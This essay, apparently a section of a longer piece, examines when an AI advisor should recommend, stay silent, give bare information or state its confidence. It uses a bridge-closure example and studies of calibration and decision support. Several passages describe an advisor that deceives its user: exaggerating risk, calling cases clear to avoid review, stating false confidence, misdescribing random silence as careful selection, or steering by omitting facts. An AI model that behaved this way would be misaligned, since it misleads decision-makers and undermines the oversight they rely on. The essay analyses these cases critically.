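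### Higher stakes and unequal mistakes

If the loss from every wrong decision becomes ten times as large, the expected losses from advice and silence both grow tenfold, so the choice between them stays the same. A review adds a fixed loss that doesn't grow with the stakes. Suppose the question is whether to repaint the railings this year, and a wrong decision means a loss of 10. In a doubtful case, the expected loss is then 3 from silence, 3.5 from advice and about 6.7 from a review. The review becomes worthwhile when the loss from a wrong decision is more than about 39.

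However, high stakes alone do not justify a review. In clear cases this reviewer introduces more errors than he removes, so higher stakes make the review more harmful. If he overturned only 1% of right recommendations instead of 5%, he would remove about two more errors than he introduced per 100 clear cases, and his fee would be worth paying if a wrong decision cost more than about 244.

So far both mistakes have cost the same, which is unlikely for a bridge. Suppose instead that a needless closure costs 20 and leaving a cracked bridge open costs 180. The official should close the bridge when

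chance of a crack > 20 / (20 + 180) = 10%

Suppose the advisor puts the chance of a crack at 35%. When the two mistakes had equal losses, its best recommendation was to keep the bridge open, with an expected loss of 35, but staying silent was better. With the new losses, keeping the bridge open has an expected loss of 63, and closing it has an expected loss of 13. Silence has an expected loss of about 23 if the official is wrong 30% of the time whether or not there is a crack. The advisor should now recommend closing the bridge, even though the bridge is probably sound and the advisor is as uncertain about the girder as before.

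The range in which the advisor should stay silent also shifts, from a 30–70% chance of a crack with equal losses to about 5–21% with the unequal losses. An advisor that always withheld advice below a fixed level of confidence that there is a crack would be silent in the wrong cases.

At the Princeton bridge, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 16%, because the loss from closing is about 16% of the loss from a failure. In medicine, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed estimates of how likely tuberculosis must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of the drugs gave 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%.

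One possible explanation is that doctors mind harm they cause by treating more than harm they allow by not treating. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The official may likewise fear anger over a needless closure more than a small chance of collapse. The advisor can tell her what threshold her figures imply and ask whether she means it, but it shouldn't replace her figures with its own without telling her.

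### If the probabilities are wrong

The calculation assumes that the advisor knows how likely it is to be right. If it could not tell clear cases from doubtful ones, it could do no better than to advise every time, which would be right 85% of the time and give an average loss of 15. Telling them apart, and having a good reviewer for the doubtful ones, lowers the average loss by 4.25, to 10.75. If the advisor mistook half the doubtful cases for clear ones, the average loss would be about 12.9.

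Chow's rule has the same weakness. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still treats it as the standard for optimal rejection, but the proof requires the true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to know exactly in practice. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and refusals when the estimates are inaccurate, and a separate threshold for each category can do better. For the official, that could mean requiring different levels of confidence for "close" and "keep open".

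Errors are especially hard to anticipate in novel cases, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes from ambiguous ones. A strain reading is ambiguous if sound and cracked girders both produce it, and the advisor can learn from past bridges how often it misjudges such readings. A broken sensor may produce readings unlike any in the advisor's training data. The advisor then has no past errors of that kind to count, so its usual confidence may mean little, and it needs some other way to recognise that the case is unfamiliar.

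The official's 70% is also an estimate, and it may not hold in every case, because cases that are hard for the advisor may be hard for her too. If she is right in only 60% of the doubtful cases, silence has an expected loss of 40 there, and unreviewed advice, at 35, is better.

### If the official doesn't always follow

In *The impact of monitoring on decision making*, Glisic, Adriaenssens and Zonta (2012) observe that bridge managers often decide by experience or common sense, somewhat regardless of what a monitoring system indicates. Suppose the official follows reviewed advice half the time and otherwise decides as she would have alone. A review in a doubtful case then brings the loss to 28.6, barely below the 30 for silence, because the review adds to the loss even when she ignores its conclusion.

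*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds this into a model of an AI system that advises on a series of decisions. The system has to learn how likely the person is to follow each piece of advice, and it can also say nothing. It incurs a small penalty each time it speaks, so it advises only when the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. Advice is unlikely to gain that much if it goes to an expert who is already doing well, or to a struggling person who would ignore it.

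Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that when people often ignore advice, the best advice can differ from the best decision. An official who would never close a road on a computer's advice might still agree to ban lorries from it. Recommending the ban could then prevent more harm than recommending closure, but presenting it as the advisor's first choice would mislead her. The advisor can avoid this by telling her that closure is safest and a lorry ban is the next best option.

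Advice also takes time to deal with. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) defines the value of advice as the improvement in decisions minus the burden of engaging with it. Advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the person's own judgment, and experts spend time resolving contradictions. For an engineer who is right 90% of the time, the advisor's clear recommendations reduce the loss from 10 to 5 if she follows them. If resolving the disagreements adds more than 5 per case on average, she is better off without the recommendations.

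### If the advisor wants something else

The calculation also assumes that the advisor and the official want the same thing. Their preferences can differ even if neither is selfish or irrational. In Bolognani and colleagues' example, a cautious manager would close the bridge at a smaller change in strain than the owner would, though both read the sensors the same way. In another version, with a manager who liked risk and a higher chance of damage (55%), the sensors had a negative value for the owner. She would have paid up to $10,562 to stop him from using them, because he would sometimes have kept the bridge open when she wanted it closed.

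In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an informed advisor can communicate when its interests differ from the decision-maker's. The advisor knows something she doesn't, and it can send any message without direct penalty. She cannot check the message, but she understands what the advisor wants and takes that into account. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

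Suppose damage to the bridge runs from 0 (none) to 1 (about to fall), with every level equally likely. The official can choose any traffic restriction from 0 to 1 and wants it to equal the damage. The advisor aims for a restriction that is stricter by *b*, perhaps because its training penalised missed cracks more heavily than false alarms. If *b* were 0.1 and the official took the advisor's reports at face value, it would report damage of 0.4 as 0.5. Knowing this, the official would subtract 0.1, which would give the advisor a reason to exaggerate further, so she cannot rely on it to report the exact damage.

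A vaguer report can remove the advisor's reason to lie. Suppose the advisor says only whether the damage is below or above 0.3. The official then sets the restriction at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the damage is exactly 0.3, the advisor would like a restriction of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.15 when the damage is lower and 0.65 when the damage is higher, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 the damage is on.

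Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of such a game, meaning a pattern of reports and responses that neither side would gain by changing, has this form. The advisor reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired an error in part of the proof, but the theorem stands.) In this example, where each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred restriction, a formula in Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides, makes each interval longer than the one before it by 4*b*. *N* intervals therefore fit only if

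2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

When *b* is 0.01, the advisor's reports can distinguish up to seven levels of damage. When *b* is 0.1, they can distinguish two, and when it is 0.25 or more, the advisor can communicate nothing. This hurts both the advisor and the decision-maker. Wolitzky shows that, with these preferences, the advisor also does better on average when its reports are more informative, so it would benefit from being able to prove that it was telling the truth.

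An official who must either close the bridge or keep it open may learn even less. If the advisor wants the bridge closed whatever its condition, she learns nothing from its recommendation to close it. The theory also assumes that she knows what the advisor wants. If she wrongly thinks it shares her aims, she will be misled rather than just uninformed.

### How much each response depends on good faith

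Of the possible responses, an independent review can depend least on the advisor's good faith. The advisor has little influence over the result if the official chooses the engineer and the engineer takes new readings. It has more influence if it decides when the official needs a review. An advisor could then avoid all review by calling every case clear, and the average loss in the bridge example would rise from 10.75 back to 15, even if its recommendations were otherwise the best it could make.

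An advisor has less room to mislead the official if she can check its reasons. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which someone can withhold information but not lie. If the advisor invents a rust stain, the official can shine a torch on the spot and see that nothing is there. If the stain is real, she still depends on the advisor to tell her that an inspector looked at it last month and found it harmless.

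Silence requires more trust, because she can see that the advisor has declined but not why. The advisor may be unsure, or its maker may want to avoid paying for a repair. If she doesn't take silence to mean that the bridge is safe, the harm is limited, because she falls back on her own judgment, with an expected loss of 30.

Of the possible responses, stating a confidence depends most on the advisor's good faith. The advisor can say "95%" as easily as "65%", and the official could find nothing under the deck tonight that would show the number was false. Since she follows whatever advice she gets, an advisor trying to make her fail could confidently recommend the opposite of what it believed. She would then be wrong in 85% of cases, at an average loss of 85. Only a record of many such statements, compared with what inspectors later found, could expose the deception.

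## Withholding the recommendation

If the advisor withholds its recommendation, the official relies on her own judgment. In the doubtful bridge cases, that was better than unreviewed advice, because she was right 70% of the time and the advisor only 65%. A real advisor has to estimate these figures, as well as how likely she is to follow the advice, since advice she ignores takes up her time and changes nothing.

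### Deciding when to speak

Wolczynski and colleagues combine these estimates in a rule for cases where the person has already formed a view and the advisor disagrees with it:

gain from speaking = chance she follows × (expected loss from her choice − expected loss from the advice) − cost of resolving the disagreement

The advisor gives its recommendation only if it expects that to reduce the total loss. Suppose the official wants to keep the bridge open, a wrong decision either way causes a loss of 100, and the advisor puts the chance of a serious crack at 80%. The expected loss is then 80 if the bridge stays open and 20 if it closes. If she follows such advice half the time and resolving the disagreement adds a loss of 5, speaking reduces the expected loss by 0.5 × (80 − 20) − 5 = 25. If the advisor put the chance at 55%, the reduction would be 0.5 × (55 − 45) − 5 = 0, so it would stay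 silent. Under this rule, speaking also has no benefit if she already intends to close the bridge, although hearing that the advisor agrees might stop her from changing her mind later.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained an early system for choosing when to give advice. Their example was American judges' decision whether to release a defendant before trial, where an algorithm estimates how likely the defendant is to break the terms of release. Noti and Chen took 6,250 earlier predictions by laypeople and labelled each by whether the algorithm's estimate had been closer to the truth. They then trained a second model to predict this from the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own first estimate. The second model predicts whether the advice is more accurate than the person's estimate, but not whether the person will follow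 it.

They tested the model on 1,096 online workers, who each estimated the risk for 50 defendants. Everyone gave a first estimate alone. What they saw next depended on their group:

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | How often that was the right choice | Mean squared error of final estimates | Violators rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.281 | 36% |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.230 | 42% |
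| At random | 58.4% | 0.245 | 44% |
| When the model expected it to help | 74.1% | 0.219 | 51% |
| Whenever it really was closer to the truth | 100% | 0.175 | 38% |

Advising was the right choice in only 42% of cases, because in the other 58% the person's first estimate was already at least as good as the algorithm's. Selective advice led to slightly more accurate final estimates than constant advice. Copying the algorithm every time would have done better still, with an error of about 0.20, but people who always saw its estimate adopted it in only 31% of the cases where they had first disagreed. The last row of the table assumes the advisor knows the outcome, so no real advisor could match it, but it shows how much could be gained from better timing.

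The selective advisor also had a drawback. Participants who used it rated 51% of the defendants who went on to break their release terms as low-risk, compared with 42% under constant advice, but they raised fewer false alarms. The model had learned only which estimate was closer, with no extra weight on missed dangers. An advisor trained the same way on bridges might stay silent about too many cracks.

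Constant advice also changed the estimates people made before seeing the advice on a case. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero. People working alone gave an estimate of zero 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Those who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped giving zeros, while those with selective advice gave them 11% of the time. An engineer who sees the advisor's opinion on every bridge might similarly lose a habit of judgment that would have let them catch one of the advisor's errors.

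### Fitting the silence to the person

Noti and Chen used one policy for everybody, but in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang fitted the advisor to each person. The system first learns how a person responds to advice by giving her practice cases. She makes a decision, states her confidence, sees advice that contradicts her, and accepts or rejects it. People are generally less likely to accept such advice when they are confident in their own answer.

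In the 2022 version, the advisor spoke only if the official was at least 50% likely to accept its recommendation. This cut-off can keep the advisor quiet when it has something important to say. If the advisor is 95% sure of a crack and the official has a 40% chance of listening, speaking still gains 0.4 × 90 − 5 = 31. The later rule, given above, has no cut-off, so the advisor should speak even with a 10% chance of being followed, because speaking still gains 0.1 × 90 − 5 = 4.

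Wolczynski and colleagues tested the later version on simulated experts. One was a heart specialist who diagnosed 90% of men correctly but only 60% of women, and was 97.5% confident about both. Most patients were men, but 65% of the times the selective advisor contradicted the specialist, the patient was a woman. The specialist was also nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about women as that of a conventional advisor, because the selective advisor had learned to give advice when it could be both accurate and confident. In another simulation, missing a disease was three times as bad as diagnosing one that wasn't there. The selective advisor raised the expert's number of errors by 17.6% but reduced the total loss, because nearly all the extra errors were false diagnoses.

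These results show that the method works if people behave as the simulation assumes. The official would be harder to model because she has never dealt with an alarm and has no practice cases. The advisor would have to rely on how similar people behave and on her answers to its questions. Rewarding the system for convincing advice might also teach it to choose points the official will accept over points she needs to hear, so its maker should check for omissions as well as errors.

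### How silence affects later advice

If an advisor sometimes withholds its recommendation, people may become less likely to follow the advice it does give, or more likely. Noti and Chen found signs of the second effect. Among participants who saw advice at random times, those who happened to receive less of it followed it more often. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested the question directly and found that the effect depends on the person.

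The researchers analysed the answers of 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing a pension. Each question had two good options and several bad ones. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI system's response, but never learned whether they had been right. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the system would offer recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you". On two of the middle four questions, this group saw only the words "No advice available."

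The researchers chose the silent questions at random so they could measure how people respond to an advisor that is sometimes silent, separately from any skill it might have in choosing when to speak. Every recommendation in both groups was for a good option, so the quality of the advice was the same. On the last two questions, both groups always received a recommendation to switch to a good option they had not chosen.

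Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2% of those who had always received advice accepted these last recommendations, compared with 53.3% of those who had sometimes received none. Among the other 340, acceptance was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% after silence. The researchers had planned to test whether silence affected the two groups differently, and it did (*p* = 0.016 with statistical controls and 0.027 without). The drop among the other 340 was not statistically significant on its own, so the experiment doesn't establish that silence made them less likely to accept advice.

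For the self-rated experts, silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice. On questions they had first answered wrongly, they accepted about 60% of the advice at the start in both groups. Later, this fell to 41% with constant advice but was 67% in the group that had experienced silence. The researchers think that constantly weighing advice wears confident people out. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the system was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance.

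The "experts" were only slightly more accurate than everyone else. On the first six questions, their unaided answers were right about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the others. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded when the advisor withheld its recommendation. An advisor that speaks less to people who sound sure of themselves may therefore keep their attention without having any reason to trust their judgment.

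Silence also immediately worsened the choices of people who did not rate themselves as experts. During the middle four questions, they ended up with a good option 84% of the time if the system was sometimes silent, and 93% if it always advised. An advisor that withheld only its weakest advice would do less harm than this one, which withheld good advice at random. The later increase in acceptance could not make anyone's answer worse, because the advice was never wrong. With a fallible advisor, some of that increase might be overreliance.

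The experiment took about 15 minutes, and its participants had no money at stake in the choices. They also believed a false description of the system. A deployed advisor that withheld recommendations at random but described this as careful selection would be deceiving its users.

### Information without a recommendation

The advisor can also report what it has found and leave the official to draw the conclusion. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) provides evidence for this middle course from a flight-simulator experiment on icing, the build-up of ice that can change how an aircraft flies. The pilots' aid was a proposed "smart icing system", which uses the whole aircraft as its ice sensor by measuring how ice affects performance and control (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002).

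Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for handling it. Both displays helped when the system was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with none. The harm was greatest with commands and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter concludes that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work, including medicine and process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

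A likely reason is that a pilot who sees only a description still has to work out a response, and may notice that the description doesn't fit how the aircraft is handling. With nine pilots in each group, the size of the advantage is uncertain. More importantly for the official, the pilots knew how to fly. An engineer could use a report that strain in the third girder has risen by 60 microstrain, but the official could not. She needs to know what could have caused the reading, such as a crack or a loose sensor, and what each cause would mean for traffic.

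An advisor can also steer a decision by choosing which facts to report. If it mentions the rise in strain but leaves out that the other girders look normal, the official will probably close the bridge, even though the advisor never recommended closing it. An advisor that gives information instead of a recommendation should include the facts that count against the obvious conclusion.

### Speaking only when something looks wrong

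Clinics in Nairobi have used an advisor that stays in the background until it detects a possible mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) is a study of this tool, AI Consult, at the Penda Health chain of clinics. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, treat most patients there. An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. The newer version runs OpenAI's GPT-4o on the patient's notes each time the clinician finishes a section.

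A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, and the clinician can open it or ignore it. Red marks a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians between January and April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

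Well-timed alerts were not enough to achieve this. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts corrected only slightly more of the problems than clinicians for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with others. Clinicians began to act on more alerts. They also learned to avoid triggering them, and the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. But comparing clinicians by unresolved alerts counts justified disagreement as failure, so it could encourage them to rely on the tool even when it is wrong.

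OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters also saw only the notes, so the tool may have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes. Patients' own reports were less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

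A later randomised trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and measured whether treatment failed within 14 days. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without, a difference that was not significant. Blinded reviewers again judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool. Both findings can be true because most patients recover anyway. If the tool prevented 15% of failures, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, a change too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

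Individual patients may still have benefited. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent an infant home with an undetected heart defect if the tool had not been checking her work. According to epocrates, reviewers also found more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, which leaves fewer than 100 that were not.

### The case against silence

Withholding a recommendation can do the most harm to the people who are least able to decide alone. An advisor that relies only on its own confidence will withhold recommendations on hard cases, where the official may be even less accurate than the advisor. Comparing the advisor's likely accuracy with the official's, as Wolczynski and colleagues do, reduces this problem but depends on estimating her ability correctly. If the advisor has little information about how well she would decide alone, it should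 be less ready to withhold its recommendation.

People also draw conclusions from an advisor's silence, whether or not it intends them to. The first design of AI Consult showed nothing when it found no problem, and clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick. But what people should conclude from silence depends on the advisor's policy for staying silent. Suppose one bridge in ten has a serious crack, and an alarm detects 80% of cracks and goes off falsely at 5% of sound bridges. If that alarm is silent, the chance of a serious crack is only about 2%. An advisor following Chow's rule, with the equal losses used earlier, is silent when it puts that chance between 30% and 70%. The official might mistake this advisor's silence for the alarm's and send the school buses across.

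In her case, an advisor that withholds its recommendation until she asks again also favours one of the options in practice, because the bridge stays open to traffic if nobody acts.

If people sue the advisor's maker over bad recommendations but never over missing ones, the maker loses nothing when the advisor declines to give one. Under Chow's rule, a maker with no loss from declining would have the advisor speak only when certain. The official would bear the loss whenever it declined. The maker may sincerely call this caution. To check whether it is, someone has to record what happened after the advisor declined and count the mistakes its advice would have prevented.

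These objections are weaker against an advisor that withholds only its recommendation than against one that says nothing, because the first can still share what it knows and admit that it is declining. An advisor can also have good reasons to decline. The doctors who gave up correct diagnoses because an AI system disagreed would have done better if it had kept quiet. If the advisor has no sound basis for a recommendation, giving one to look helpful could replace the official's reasonable caution with a guess.

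### What to tell the official

On the evening of the original alarm, the advisor should not withhold its recommendation. It has found probable cracking, and the official has no method of her own for judging the girder. Suppose instead that the sensor on the third girder starts sending readings unlike any the advisor has processed before. It might tell her:

"I can't recommend whether to close the bridge tonight. Since four o'clock, the sensor on the third girder has been sending readings I don't know how to interpret. It may have come loose, or the girder may be damaged. The other sensors look normal, but they could miss a crack in that girder. My lack of a recommendation doesn't mean that the bridge is safe. Unless someone closes it, buses will start crossing at seven, so you will need to decide before then. I can help you find someone to look at it tonight."

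An engineer would need less. The advisor could tell her that it has no recommendation, that the third-girder sensor has been out of range since four o'clock, and that the other readings are normal, then attach the data.

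## Stating how uncertain the advice is

An advisor can state how likely its recommendation is to be wrong. For this to help the official, the stated probability has to match how often the advisor is wrong, and knowing it has to lead her to a better decision. Either condition can be met without the other, since even a perfectly calibrated probability may not change her decision, and a badly calibrated one may happen to worry her enough to call an engineer.

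### How well calibrated current models are

How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated its chance for each problem before attempting them. Luis Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on reading values from charts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could name the person who wrote a text.

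| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving open problems | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Naming an author | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
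| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |

The mathematics result is the most extreme. The model's own estimates implied that it would resolve about 54 of the 87 problems that counted, but it resolved nine. The method probably widened the gap, because the model picked the problems it rated most promising, and these would include many whose difficulty it had underestimated. The model was also predicting whether it would find an answer, whereas the bridge advisor must judge whether the answer it already has is right.

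GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence matched its accuracy on the charts almost exactly. Sánchez's harder questions required combining facts from several financial documents. The model answered 83% of these correctly when it had only the relevant documents and 79% when it had to find them among others. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence on such questions whether they were right or wrong, though some of the results depend on the grading method. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 percentage points when they judged whether text contained hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). It also found that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. An advisor that is well calibrated on exam questions could therefore be poorly calibrated on questions about girders, so its maker would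 have to measure its calibration on bridges.

Some models state their uncertainty about as well as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed among the four options and honestly stated 25% would average 0.1875.

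Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. One volunteer with a minute per question is a weak standard, and newer models have since appeared, but the test shows that good calibration is possible on questions this varied.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Even badly calibrated probabilities can rank cases usefully. In Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, the model resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of resolving, and only 5 of the other 70. A county engineer with ten alarms and one free evening could start with the bridge the advisor rates most likely to be cracked, even if the advisor's percentages are all too high.

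Ranking an advisor's answers by its confidence does not always show which are more likely to be right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged people's ages from their writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, but the relationship was weak.

If an advisor's confidence figures are consistently too high, its maker can correct them. For example, if alarms at "90%" turn out to be real 60% of the time, the advisor can state 60% instead. The correction doesn't make the advisor any better at telling real alarms from false ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, rescaled GPT-4.1's confidence in a task where it picked out puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. Its raw confidence averaged 97%, though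 it chose the right piece only 53% of the time. Rescaling lowered the average to 53%, but the new figures separated right choices from wrong ones no better than the old ones.

Researchers use the term discrimination for an AI's ability to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. They often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

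Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5%, it would have had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Yona and colleagues therefore want models to give uncertain answers and state the uncertainty. This keeps the right answers available, but a person who cannot check the uncertain answers still has to decide what to do with each one.

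### What readers infer from the wording

Most of the figures above exist only because researchers asked for them. The blog Conversable Economist quotes a February 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI tools usually give no good indication of their confidence, or sound completely certain. The reader then has to guess from the prose how reliable the advice is.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people estimate the chance that a model's answer is right. They first recorded the probability that each of three models internally assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see. Participants then made their own estimates after reading the question, the answer and the model's explanation. Each participant judged answers to 40 questions, many of them on specialised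 subjects. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations.

The models' internal probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Little of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful reached the readers, who also tended to think the models were more accurate than they were.

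In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length. Readers trusted an answer least when it began with "I am not sure", more with "I am somewhat sure" and most with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their trust but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An advisor that adds three paragraphs on metal fatigue may therefore seem surer to the official than one that gives the same conclusion in a sentence. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but newer models will not necessarily change readers' habit of trusting longer explanations.

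Small differences in phrasing can also affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". They relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's" (68%). The published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small gaps mean little. Still, a 32-point difference between near-synonyms is a good reason for an advisor to state its confidence as a number.

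### Experiments on expressing doubt

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged wording with people who answered medical questions with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, and that a more impersonal phrase was less effective. Kim and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy rose with the first-person phrase, so Poelitz and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they describe the experiment as showing lower acceptance without better accuracy.

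Villavicencio and colleagues then tested where in an answer to show uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI system's answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A fourth saw individual words shaded in red according to how uncertain the model was when it produced them. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

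None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the AI slightly more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67% for the group that saw no uncertainty. People who saw the diagram checked outside sources less. They clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the diagram, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that participants treated the diagram as a check in itself. In the bridge case, a chart with a percentage beside every step might make the official less likely to call an engineer.

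The percentages came from the model and nobody had calibrated them against results, so the experiment does not show what effect accurate figures would have. The displays also differed in both their design and how uncertainty was calculated, so the drop in outside checking may come more from this particular diagram than from its level of detail.

Poelitz and colleagues separated the effect of hedging from the quality of the hedges. In their puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI system picks one from 24 that the person cannot see. In the study, 210 people read recordings of these exchanges and decided whether to accept the AI's choice, which was right only about 36% of the time. The groups differed in the information they received:

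| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece as well | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the real errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The usual message and the puzzle board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

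With the usual message, people accepted right and wrong choices equally often. Hedges helped a great deal when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them only to wrong choices. A real advisor doesn't know the answers, so it must hedge based on its own uncertainty, and those hedges lowered acceptance of right choices as well as wrong ones. People would have made the correct decision about 56% of the time with the description alone, 67% with the researchers' hedges and 54% with hedges based on the AI's uncertainty.

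The small drop from 56% to 54% could be chance, but there was no sign of improvement. About 69% of the AI's hedges fell on wrong choices, compared with about 64% if it had hedged at random. When the AI hedged on a right choice, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. An advisor should therefore hedge selectively only if past cases show that its doubts distinguish its wrong choices from its right ones.

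### When an accurate figure changes nothing

Better hedges would solve only part of the problem. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers judged the model's reliability better, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

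The official can be in the same position. The advisor is right in 65% of the doubtful bridge cases. If the official would be right in only 60% of them on her own, she can learn from a perfectly calibrated "65%" that a case is doubtful, but her best choice is still to follow the advice. Stating the figure doesn't improve her decision, and it does harm if it leads her to reject the advice.

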